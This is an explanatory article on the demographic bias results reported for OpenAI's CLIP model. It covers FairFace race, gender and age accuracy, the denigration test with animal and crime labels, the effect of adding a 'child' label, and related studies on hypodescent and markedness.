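# Demographic bias findings in the CLIP paper: FairFace classification and denigration harms

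## How CLIP chooses a label, and what the authors meant by denigration

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. OpenAI released it in January 2021. Older image classifiers used categories that their makers had fixed in advance. CLIP's users can type in any list of labels, and the model sorts pictures among them without further training. This is called zero-shot classification. To test how this sorting treats different groups of people, OpenAI's researchers ran photographs of faces through the model with labels for race, gender and age. They then added labels such as "gorilla" and "criminal" and counted who received them.

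Four OpenAI documents report the findings. The fullest account is in section 7.1 of the original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI's blog post announcing the model, *CLIP*, gives only one result from the animal and crime labels, on age. OpenAI's *Model Card*, a short statement of what the model is for and where it fails, mentions "significant disparities" by race and gender on those labels but gives no rates. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, August 2021) revisits the same tests. Five of its six authors had also worked on the original paper. It identifies the version used in the animal and crime test as ViT-L/14, one of the larger forms of the part of CLIP that processes images.

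CLIP is old by the standards of the field, but people still use it heavily. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, counted 23.7 million downloads of the smaller version, ViT-B/32, in the month to late July 2026. These counts vary widely. For ViT-L/14, the site showed 28.8 million a month in spring 2026 but 6.4 million in late August. The counts also include many automatic and repeated downloads, so they don't measure the number of users. OpenAI's *Model Card* puts any deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope, but download counts can't show how many developers comply.

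### From captions to scores

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a long list of numbers called a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together to match images with their text, using 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one. At each step, the training program compared every picture with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the mismatched ones lower.

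This procedure doesn't require anyone to define a dog, a thief or a race, because the model learns its associations with those words from the pictures that people put next to them. OpenAI gathered the data in what it calls "a mostly non-interventionist manner", though only from sites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. The company warns that the data leans towards richer countries and younger, male internet users.

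To classify a picture, CLIP repeats the comparison with the user's labels in place of the captions. The user usually wraps each label in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the program computes the cosine similarity between that vector and the picture's. This is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Call the similarity for label *j* *s<sub>j</sub>*. The program multiplies each similarity by a scale factor and applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

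$$p_j = \frac{\exp(100\, s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(100\, s_k)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every label on the list, and the model's answer is the label with the largest share. The factor of 100 is the upper limit that Radford and colleagues set on a value the model learned in training. OpenAI's published code uses the same factor, and *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for later CLIP-type models.

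Multiplying the similarities by 100 before taking exponentials magnifies small differences, so a gap of 0.01 between two similarities becomes a ratio of *e*, about 2.7 to 1, between their shares. The sample code in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository classifies a picture of a diagram using the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". The first label receives 99.3% and the second 0.4%. By the formula, this result needs a difference of only about 0.055 in cosine similarity.

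The shares are also relative to the list. If a user offers only "dog" and "cat" and feeds in a photograph of a teapot, CLIP will pick one of the two, possibly with a high percentage, because it has no built-in answer for "none of these". Radford and colleagues count being able to choose only from the concepts in the user's list among the model's limitations. So when CLIP attaches "suspicious person" to a face, the phrase fitted the picture better than the others on the list, but it may still have fitted poorly.

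Suppose a photograph of a white teenage boy has a similarity of 0.22 with "white man", 0.23 with "suspicious person" and 0.21 with "criminal". CLIP would choose "suspicious person". If the user added the label "child", with a similarity of 0.25, CLIP would choose "child" instead.

| Label (invented figures) | Similarity | Share with three labels | Share after adding "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| white man | 0.22 | 24% | 4% |
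| suspicious person | 0.23 | 67% | 11% |
| criminal | 0.21 | 9% | 2% |
| child | 0.25 | – | 83% |

With three labels to choose from, CLIP classifies the boy as a "suspicious person" by a wide margin, but adding "child" as a fourth label changes its choice to "child". The model is the same in both runs. The similarity with "suspicious person" is still 0.23, and that label still beats "white man" by 2.7 to 1, but "child" now takes most of the total probability.

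Under this formula, adding a label either moves a picture to the new label or leaves its label unchanged. Adding harmless labels can therefore only reduce the number of people the model labels as criminals or animals, or leave it the same. The size of the drop depends on how well the new labels fit. In OpenAI's test, adding "child" cut the rate of criminal and animal labels for people aged 0 to 20 from about 32.3% to about 8.7%.

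Radford and colleagues use the term "class design" for choosing and wording labels, and they treat it as a source of bias in addition to the training data. OpenAI found that CLIP's classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error. The rate at which CLIP mislabels a group therefore depends on the label set as well as the model.

### The faces and their categories

The photographs came from FairFace, a dataset that two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles built to correct the heavy overrepresentation of white faces in earlier collections. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) explain that they took most of their 108,501 faces from YFCC-100M, a public collection of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and added some from Twitter and online newspapers. They first labelled 7,125 randomly chosen faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's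 pictures, then adjusted how many images they drew from each country. In the later stages they left out the United States and Europe because they already had enough white faces.

OpenAI took part of CLIP's training data from the same Flickr collection, so the training set may have included some of the test faces with their captions, though not with FairFace's labels.

Each face has one of seven race labels: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. It also has a gender label, female or male, and one of nine age bands: 0–2, 3–9, 10–19, one for each decade from 20–29 to 60–69, and over 70.

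To label FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each image to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they tried three new workers, and they discarded the image if those disagreed too. Because the labels were still noisy, they trained a classifier on them, ran it on the same dataset, and checked by hand the images on which the classifier and workers differed. The people in the photographs had no say in their labels, so "Black" or "10–19" in a FairFace result describes how a face looked to online workers.

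FairFace's race categories started from those of the US Census Bureau. Kärkkäinen and Joo split off groups that in their view "look clearly distinct", such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people. They counted Latino as a race that an observer can judge from the face, while acknowledging that others often treat it as an ethnicity. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples. Some of the resulting groups are hard to tell apart in practice. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their own classifier on three outside sets of photographs, it matched the human label for about 93% of White faces, 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. The classifier may be partly to blame, but the gap suggests that "Latino" is a much less well-defined category of face than the label implies.

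In footnotes to the paper and the blog post, OpenAI's researchers also write that race and gender classifications have inherent problems, and that FairFace leaves out entire large demographic groups, "effectively erasing such categories". They call the categories reductive and say they used them only to allow comparison with earlier work. That is a fair reason for a benchmark, but the tests provide no results for Native Americans or for anyone whom neither "female" nor "male" describes.

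### Denigration

The paper takes its idea of harm from Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reported at the time that Crawford divided the harms of biased systems into two kinds. An allocative harm occurs when a system gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms arise "when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", which can happen even if nobody loses a loan or a job.

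The notes on the talk at Packt Hub, a publisher's technology site, list five kinds of representational harm:

- stereotyping;
- failures of recognition, in which a system makes a group invisible;
- denigration, which covers culturally offensive or inappropriate labels;
- under-representation;
- ex-nomination, in which a dominant group goes unnamed and so passes for the norm.

Crawford's example of denigration was a search engine's autocomplete suggestions for "jews should". Some later researchers use a different word for the same concept. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), for example, uses "disparagement" because "denigration" rests on the metaphor of blackening a reputation.

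Agarwal and colleagues define denigration harms as "offensive or disparaging outputs by the model", which is the definition that fits the CLIP test most closely. It is narrower than Crawford's account of representational harm because it covers only the model's output, so a researcher can count cases without asking who saw the label or how it affected them. It is also wider, because it includes any insulting label on anybody, such as a white man whom the model calls a thief, whereas Crawford's definition concerns the subordination of groups. Comparing rates between groups brings the two definitions closer together. The count still measures only the model's tendency to produce such labels under test conditions, and whether anyone is harmed depends on what people build with the model.

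Because representational harm is hard to define precisely, counting is an attractive way to study it. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), a study of the site's photo-cropping software, notes that allocative harm may be easier to quantify and argues that researchers should address representational harm too. The two kinds of harm also overlap. Crawford cited work by Latanya Sweeney, who had found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement may turn the applicant down. The crime labels in the CLIP test involve the same stereotype of Black people as criminals.

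The animal labels have a more specific history. In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that the new Google Photos app had tagged pictures of him and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, which also reported that the app had been tagging dogs as horses a few weeks earlier. Both mistakes confuse one species with another, but tagging Black people as gorillas also repeats an old racist insult.

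That insult has a long history in science as well as in popular culture. European scholars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries interpreted the anatomical similarity between humans and apes in racial terms, and *Simian Selves* describes how apes came to represent colonised peoples in scientific writing and in zoos. The association persists. *Intersectional dehumanization in faces* cites experiments by Goff and colleagues in which White Americans often linked Black people with apes, and this affected how they behaved. An ape label on a Black person's photograph therefore does damage that the same label on a White person's does not, so the harm would be unequal even if error rates were the same for every race.

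Google responded by stopping its software from labelling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later, reporters tested the app on 44 images for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys in the set. Two former employees blamed the original error on a shortage of photographs of Black people in the training data. A company spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

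Google could do that because it controlled the list of labels, whereas OpenAI does not control the labels that CLIP users type in. Agarwal and colleagues write that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result".

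## Benchmark evidence: how accurately CLIP classified race, gender and age

Before adding the animal and crime labels, Radford and colleagues used a zero-shot test and a linear probe to measure how often CLIP could reproduce FairFace's own labels for race, gender and age. The zero-shot test measures what a user gets by typing in labels. For the linear probe, the researchers left out the text encoder and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on CLIP's image vectors for FairFace's labelled faces. The probe measures what information those vectors hold.

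The CLIP paper lists, for comparison, the results Kärkkäinen and Joo published for their own FairFace classifier. The CLIP team also fitted a linear probe to an older model that Facebook had trained to predict hashtags on Instagram photos. The table gives the percentage of faces each model classified correctly, first for White faces and then for all other faces.

| Model | Race (White / others) | Gender (White / others) | Age (White / others) |
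|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace's own model | 93.7 / 75.4 | 94.2 / 94.4 | 59.7 / 60.7 |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 93.4 / 92.8 | 96.5 / 97.7 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 58.3 / 91.3 | 95.9 / 97.2 | 57.1 / 54.3 |
| Linear probe on the Instagram model | 90.8 / 87.2 | 93.2 / 93.9 | 54.2 / 54.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP classified the race of White faces correctly only 58.3% of the time, 35 percentage points below the linear probe. Both versions use CLIP's image vectors, so the vectors contain the information needed to tell White faces from others, but CLIP loses that information when it matches the vectors to the text labels.

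The age scores are low, but the task is hard. Random guessing among nine bands would score about 11%, and placing a 29-year-old in the 30–39 band counts as a full error. FairFace's own model, which Kärkkäinen and Joo trained for this task, reached only about 60%.

Gender was much easier. Both versions of CLIP scored above 95% for every race category:

| Model | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
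|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on CLIP | 97.4 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 97.1 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.7 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Linear probe on the Instagram model | 91.3 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

Earlier audits found that commercial gender classifiers were most accurate on men and on lighter-skinned faces. CLIP doesn't show that pattern here, since White faces have the lowest score in both of its rows and the gaps are small.

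The exact gender figures are hard to reproduce because Radford and colleagues did not give the wording of their labels or the version of CLIP they used for these tables. A researcher's online note, *CLIP FairFace Classification*, reports an attempt with ViT-L/14 and simple phrases such as "a photo of a white man". Average accuracy was 95.1%, against 97.0% in the paper. The largest drop was for Black faces, from 96.7% to 93.2%. Accuracy was still high, but whether it exceeds 95% for every race depends on details that the paper leaves out.

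### The figures in the model card

OpenAI's *Model Card* reports that CLIP's gender accuracy ranged across races from 96.5% for White faces to 98.4% for Middle Eastern faces. CLIP was about 93% accurate in classifying race and about 63% accurate in classifying age.

All of these figures are for the linear probe. The 98.4% and 96.5% match its row exactly, and its race and age scores round to the card's averages. Zero-shot CLIP's results don't match, because its gender accuracy on White faces was 95.9%, below the card's minimum of 96%.

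The card doesn't label the figures as linear-probe results, and it leaves out the 58.3% zero-shot figure. This is a serious omission because zero-shot classification is the model's main selling point. A developer who types in race labels and expects 93% accuracy could get the wrong label for about four in ten White faces. Elsewhere, the card says that OpenAI often used linear probes and warns that they may underestimate the model's performance, but for race, the probe's score is far higher than the zero-shot score.

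### Two classes or seven?

CLIP's 91.3% accuracy on race for non-White faces would be remarkable if the model had to choose the right one of FairFace's seven categories. But if it only had to separate White from non-White faces, labelling a Latino face "Indian" would count as correct.

The paper addresses this only in its seventh footnote, where Radford and colleagues write that the comparison is difficult because FairFace's model uses two classes, "White" and "Non-White", instead of finer groups. This could mean that they also scored CLIP on two classes, to match, but it could equally mean that only CLIP's test used the finer groups.

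The footnote also seems to be wrong about FairFace. The 93.7% and 75.4% come from tables in Kärkkäinen and Joo's paper, where the race results used four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian), according to a note. A later team that repeated the test on its own CLIP-type models scored race as White or non-White and cited Kärkkäinen and Joo as the precedent. That shows how other researchers understood the setup, but it isn't independent evidence of what OpenAI did.

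Seven-way results from other researchers are more informative. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored 64.2% on FairFace's seven races, and FairFace's own model scored 72%. Merging categories to leave six races raised the scores to 70.7% and 77.7%. If Radford and colleagues had scored all seven races separately, their zero-shot figures would imply an overall accuracy of roughly 87% on a balanced set. That would put CLIP, with no training on the task, about 15 points above a classifier built for it.

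Linear probe results support the same conclusion. Other researchers fitted logistic regressions to the two smaller public versions of CLIP and got 71% and 74% accuracy on the seven races. A larger version should do somewhat better, but a jump to 93% is hard to believe. The labels also make 93% seem unlikely, because even FairFace's own classifier recognised Latino and Southeast Asian faces poorly in new photographs.

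So Radford and colleagues almost certainly scored race as White against non-White, which weakens one of the comparisons in their table. The linear probe beat FairFace's model by 17 points on non-White faces, but FairFace's model classified faces into four races, so at least part of that lead may come from the probe's easier task.

### What 58.3% means

When race is reduced to two classes, White and non-White, CLIP labeled 41.7% of White faces as non-White but only 8.7% of non-White faces as White.

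How surprising this is depends on how many labels CLIP chose from, which the paper doesn't make clear. If there were two, random guessing would score 50% on each group. But CLIP may have chosen among all seven races, with the researchers merging the six non-White answers afterwards. Random guessing would then score 14% on White faces, for which only one answer is correct, and 86% on the others, for which any of six answers counts as correct. Against that baseline, 58.3% is a fairly good result and 91.3% is unimpressive.

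If the test did require the exact race, the 58.3% would mean that CLIP assigned the other 41.7% of White faces to the six other race labels. Under that reading, the 91.3% isn't plausible, but the low figure for White faces is. *Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification* (2024) reports a seven-way test of a method built on CLIP. With prompts that named only race, the method correctly classified 8.9% of White faces, 66.4% of Black faces and 60.6% of Indian faces. White, Latino and Southeast Asian faces had some of the lowest scores throughout, which the thesis calls surprising because White people were the largest group in the data.

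CLIP probably misclassified White faces partly because FairFace's list includes similar categories, such as "Latino" and "Middle Eastern". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a CLIP model that researchers had trained further to classify race. Its scores for "White" tended to rise and fall with those for "Latino" and "Middle Eastern", and it marked White people as "unclear" more often than others. In *VariFace* (2024), where CLIP sorted a different set of faces into only Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African, it classified 97.1% of the Caucasian faces correctly, compared with 92.6% overall. The 58.3% figure is therefore specific to one set of labels and photographs and does not measure CLIP's general accuracy on White people.

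A rough calculation suggests that a badly placed boundary between "White" and everything else does not explain the whole gap. If CLIP's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, moving the boundary to the point where both groups do equally well would give about 78% accuracy on each, still well short of the linear probe's 93%. The label texts seem to separate the groups less cleanly than the image vectors allow, as well as leaning towards non-White answers.

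### Hypodescent

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) offered a more specific explanation in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*. Hypodescent, also called the one-drop rule, is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority or less advantaged group. It helped to expand slavery and enforce segregation in the United States, and psychologists have found that Americans still tend to classify mixed-race faces this way.

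To test CLIP for the same tendency, Wolfe and colleagues adapted a face-morphing experiment from that psychological research. They started with standardised photographs of American volunteers who had stated their own race. An image generator blended the face of an Asian, Black or Latino person into that of a White person of the same gender in steps of 5%, producing a series of 21 images. The researchers made 1,000 series for each pairing, then checked whether ViT-B/32 rated each image as more similar to the minority label, such as "a photo of a Black person", or to the White one.

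If CLIP treated the two labels evenly, it should assign each one to about half of the images at the midpoint. The table shows how often CLIP chose the minority label as the minority share of the blend fell.

| Blend | 75% minority | 50% minority | 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
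| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |

The effect is large for women. Even when a woman's face was three-quarters White, CLIP chose "Asian" or "Latina" about half the time. For men, CLIP leaned slightly towards "Black" in one pairing and slightly towards "White" in the other two. The psychological studies had found stronger hypodescent for men, so although CLIP may have picked up a human bias, it didn't simply copy the pattern they measured.

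In more neutral terms, the similarity with "White" barely moved across a series, while the similarity with the minority label fell as the face changed. CLIP's answer changes when the minority label's similarity drops below that of "White", and the wording of the labels can shift that point. The midpoint of a computer-made blend also may not look halfway between the two faces. Wolfe and colleagues note that the image generator may have biases, such as lightening skin, though lighter skin should have pushed the results towards "White".

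They also compared each image with 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant ones, including "murder", "jail" and "prison". Among the Black–White blends, the closer an image was to the Black label, the closer it tended to be to the unpleasant words, with correlations of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. This is directly relevant to the crime labels in OpenAI's test.

Wolfe and colleagues' interpretation of the 58.3% is weaker than their morphing experiment, whose results don't depend on it. They take the 91.3% to mean that CLIP matched people in the six other groups with their own FairFace labels. Under two-class scoring, it means only that CLIP didn't label them White. The imbalance in errors is still consistent with hypodescent, but merging seven labels into two could produce some of it. FairFace also has no information on ancestry, so the White faces that CLIP misclassified may not belong to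 people of mixed descent.

### The unmarked category

Another possible explanation for the flat "White" line is that CLIP seems to represent "a White person" as close to just "a person". In the same experiment, an image's similarity to "White" correlated much more strongly with its similarity to "person" (0.60 to 0.82) than its similarity to the minority labels did (0.11 to 0.40).

In linguistics, markedness means that the ordinary case goes without a label and the exception gets one, as with "lion" and "lioness". Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested for it by adding "a photo of a person" to FairFace's race labels and running CLIP's ViT-B/32 model on the dataset's 86,744 training images. The model ranked "a photo of a person" above every race label for 47.9% of White faces, but for at most 5.0% of faces in each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian,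 Indian and Latino groups.

By the same measure, CLIP's default person is male and in his thirties as well as White. The plain label scored higher than the gender labels for about 27% of men and 15% of women, and higher than the age labels for 59.0% of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of people over 70.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race comparison on three datasets, with "a photo of a person" and the race label that matched each face as the two options. CLIP assigned "a photo of a person" to between 33% and 54% of White faces. In two of the datasets, including FairFace, it assigned that label much less often to faces from the other groups. The finding has held up reasonably well, although the size of the difference varies with the photographs.

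Markedness would help explain the 58.3%. People who post a picture of a White man seldom write "white man" under it. CLIP would then associate the phrase only weakly with such pictures, and on a list where every label names a race, a more distinctive label could easily score higher. Nobody has checked this against CLIP's captions, because OpenAI never released the training data. The default may also affect what people build with CLIP. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites further work by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP-guided image generators lightened the skin of Black people in starting images when the prompt mentioned American identity.

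### Accuracy and fairness

Radford and colleagues argued that benchmark accuracy is only one approximation of fairness, and often a poor one in real settings, and they did not present CLIP's high scores as proof that it was fair. A model can be more accurate than other models, with smaller gaps between groups, and still affect those groups unequally. They give the example of a company that cites good results on underrepresented groups to justify using facial recognition, then deploys it in ways that affect some people more than others. Better accuracy would make that outcome more likely by removing an objection to the system.

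This argument is sound, especially for the gender results. Police or advertisers could use a classifier that is 97% accurate for every race to sort strangers by gender, and they could use it on whichever group they chose. Radford and colleagues wrote that their tests were not meant to endorse classifying people by race, gender or age in deployed systems, or to imply that the task is unproblematic. OpenAI's *Model Card* goes further and rules out surveillance and facial recognition "regardless of performance of the model".

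Accuracy is also limited because it counts every error equally. If CLIP labels a White man "Latino man" and a Black man "gorilla", each counts as one error.

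## The test with animal and crime labels, and the effect of adding "child"

Radford and colleagues ran the denigration probe to count insults separately from ordinary errors. They had CLIP give each of 10,000 FairFace photographs one label from a list of 21. Fourteen labels combined FairFace's seven races with its two genders, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). FairFace records a race and a gender for each face, so one of the 14 race-and-gender labels was always correct, and any animal or crime label was an error.

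No label on the list simply meant "person". Each of the 14 harmless labels named both a race and a gender, so if none of them fitted a face well, only the insulting labels were left.

Anyone repeating the test has to guess the wording of the prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, Radford and colleagues recommend "A photo of a {label}." as a default, but they don't say whether they used it here, or whether the labels read "white man", "white male" or something else.

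It is also slightly unclear which model was tested. Agarwal and colleagues name ViT-L/14, but the original paper by default uses "CLIP" to mean a variant of ViT-L/14 that OpenAI trained for one more pass over the data, at a higher image resolution.

### Results by race

The first two columns of figures are from the paper. The last two, calculated from them, give the sum of both rates and the proportion of that sum from non-human labels.

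| FairFace race | Non-human labels | Crime labels | Sum | Non-human part of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% | 30.8% | 47% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% | 30.4% | 18% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% | 32.0% | 24% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% | 9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 30% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

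CLIP gave 4.9% of all faces a non-human label, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. The interval for Black faces was 12.6% to 16.4%. Its lower end is well above the next-highest rate, 7.6% for Indian faces, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap.

Radford and colleagues pooled the results for the four non-human labels, so the paper doesn't show how many Black faces CLIP labelled "gorilla" and how many "animal". Both are insults, but only "gorilla" and the other ape labels repeat the slur that made the Google Photos case notorious.

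CLIP applied the crime labels most often to White and Indian faces. This is the opposite of what the stereotype of Black criminality would predict, and short summaries of the test often omit it. About three in ten Black faces received an insulting label, either crime-related or non-human, and the rates for White and Indian faces were similar. But almost half of the insulting labels on Black faces were non-human, compared with less than a fifth of those on White faces.

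Each face received only one label, so the crime column doesn't show which group CLIP links most closely with crime. A Black face that CLIP labelled "gorilla" could not also count as "criminal". Had OpenAI left out the animal labels, the crime rate would have been between 16.4% and 30.8% for Black faces and between 24.9% and 30.4% for White faces, so either group could have had the higher rate. The link that Wolfe and colleagues found between the Black label and unpleasant words suggests that CLIP links Black faces most closely with crime.

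One hypothesis for why so many White faces got a crime label, which OpenAI didn't test, is that the word "white" fits them poorly because CLIP tends to treat them as simply "a person". OpenAI's list had no such label. The nearest was "suspicious person", which, like "thief" and "criminal", refers to a human being without specifying race. Some White faces that CLIP would have labelled "person" may have received one of these crime labels instead.

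This explanation doesn't fit the results for Indian faces well. CLIP gave them crime labels almost as often as it did White faces, yet it rarely preferred "person" for them when Wolfe and Caliskan tested it. Their test used a smaller version of the model, which might explain some of the mismatch, but more likely something else raised the rate for Indian faces, and it could have raised the rate for White faces too.

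CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. These figures don't quite match the rates by race. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) lists how many faces of each race and gender are in FairFace's test portion. For a sample with that mix, the gender rates imply that about 13% of all faces received a crime label, while the race rates imply about 15%. The two should agree, since they describe the same faces. OpenAI's researchers may have taken the figures from slightly different runs, but the difference is too small to change the ranking of the groups.

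### Two misreadings of the 14%

The 14.4% for Black faces is the best-known result of the test, and published accounts have misreported it in at least two ways.

About 14% of Black faces received one of the four non-human labels, and 30.8% received one of the seven added labels, which also include three crime labels. Birhane and colleagues mistakenly give the 14% figure for all seven.

Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model* wrongly reports that roughly 14% of the images with non-human labels showed Black people. The 14% is the share of images of Black people that received such labels. The mistake stems from the wording of the CLIP paper, where Radford and colleagues give the overall rate of 4.9% and then introduce the rate for Black images with "Out of these". VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* kept those three words, and Biometric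 Update, relying on VentureBeat, misread the figure.

This version removes the disparity that the CLIP paper reported. Krishnan and colleagues found that about 14% of the faces in FairFace's test portion are Black. If Black faces had also made up 14% of the non-human errors, CLIP would have given them animal labels at the average rate. Applying the CLIP paper's rates to that mix of faces puts the Black share of those errors at about 40%.

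The paper also contains a second 14%, which is the rate of non-human labels for people of all races aged 0 to 20.

### Adding one label

Young people also received crime labels more often, at about 18% of those aged 0 to 20 compared with about 12% of those aged 20 to 60. Radford and colleagues therefore repeated the test with "child" as a twenty-second label. The table shows the percentage of each age band that received any animal or crime label.

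| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding "child" to the label set almost eliminated the animal and crime labels for children under 10 and halved their rate for those aged 10 to 19. The rate for adults barely changed. OpenAI's blog post reports a fall from 32.3% to 8.7% for the three youngest age bands combined.

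The most likely reason for the large drop is that the original list had no suitable label for a small child. If the harmless labels were phrases such as "black woman" and "white man", they all described adults. "Animal" and "suspicious person" don't imply an age, so they conflicted less with a picture of a toddler. Adding "child" provided a suitable label for young children, but it fits an 18-year-old much less well, and the list had no "teenager". That would explain why the 10–19 band improved by only half.

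Radford and colleagues conclude that class design can be a key factor in how a model behaves. The evidence is strong for children, but adding "child" left much of the problem among adults. A man in his thirties already had a label that described him, yet about one in seven people his age still received an insulting one after the change. A plain "person" label might have helped adults in the same way, but the researchers didn't report trying it.

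Since the extra label doesn't change the model itself, a developer who forgets to include "child" will get the old results.

The paper gives the results of the second run only by age, so the effect on the racial gap is unknown. Adding a label can't have raised any group's rate of insulting labels, but it may have lowered some groups' rates more than others'. If CLIP labelled White children "child" more often than Black children, the gap in non-human labels would have grown. OpenAI's *Model Card* adds that the disparities by race and gender "could shift based on how the classes were constructed".

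### Thresholds and the Members of Congress

Developers also decide how many labels to keep. In the denigration probe, CLIP gave each face only its top label, but a photo-tagging program might attach every label whose probability passes some threshold. Radford and colleagues tried this on photographs of Members of Congress, following an earlier study of commercial image-labelling services.

With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The lower threshold made the labels worse in general, and a label at 0.5% is a very weak guess, since an even split among 300 labels would give each one 0.33%. But random guesses would not have differed by gender in this way.

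The researchers then used a second list of labels, which Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance to women more often than to men, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three versions of "newsreader".

### Would anyone use these labels?

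The denigration probe tests for an error that a general photo-tagging program could make. Such a program needs the label "gorilla" for pictures taken at the zoo, and it applies the same list of labels to pictures of people, as Google Photos did in 2015. The probe is artificial in one respect, because no sensible developer would offer "gorilla" as a label for a person.

A real use is even easier to imagine for the crime labels. Radford and colleagues give the example of someone using CLIP to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. Their broader reply to the objection is that any developer can make up a category, without training data or specialist skill, and CLIP will always return an answer. With earlier systems, a bad idea took more work to carry out, because someone first had to collect and label pictures of "suspicious" people.

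Later products have strengthened this reply, because ordinary users may now type the words themselves. *Think like a human*, a page from the video search company Spot AI, describes using a CLIP-based model to match footage to customers' queries. Other surveillance systems offer similar searches, though the reports on them don't establish that they use CLIP. Chemello (2026) reported in *Surprise, Surprise* that police can search footage from Flock's roadside cameras for people by appearance. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) discusses intelligence officers who search video for behaviour, such as two men handing over a bag. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, warns in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* of constant automated watching for "suspicious" behaviour.

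The remedy that worked for children is also unavailable in a basic image search. The search ranks every picture by its similarity to one phrase, so there is no list of labels to which a developer could add "child" or "person". If a guard searches for "thief", some face will rank first even if no one in the footage has stolen anything.

The objection is still a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. A shop that used "customer", "employee" and "shoplifter" would get different rates from OpenAI's, and possibly a different ranking of groups. OpenAI's crime figures are weak support for VentureBeat's worry that biased anti-shoplifting cameras could misidentify darker-skinned people more often, since White faces received more crime labels than Black ones, though that may well happen. Radford and colleagues call the experiments "not comprehensive" and say they meant them to prompt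 further research. The test does show that an ordinary-looking list can produce insults at very different rates for different groups.

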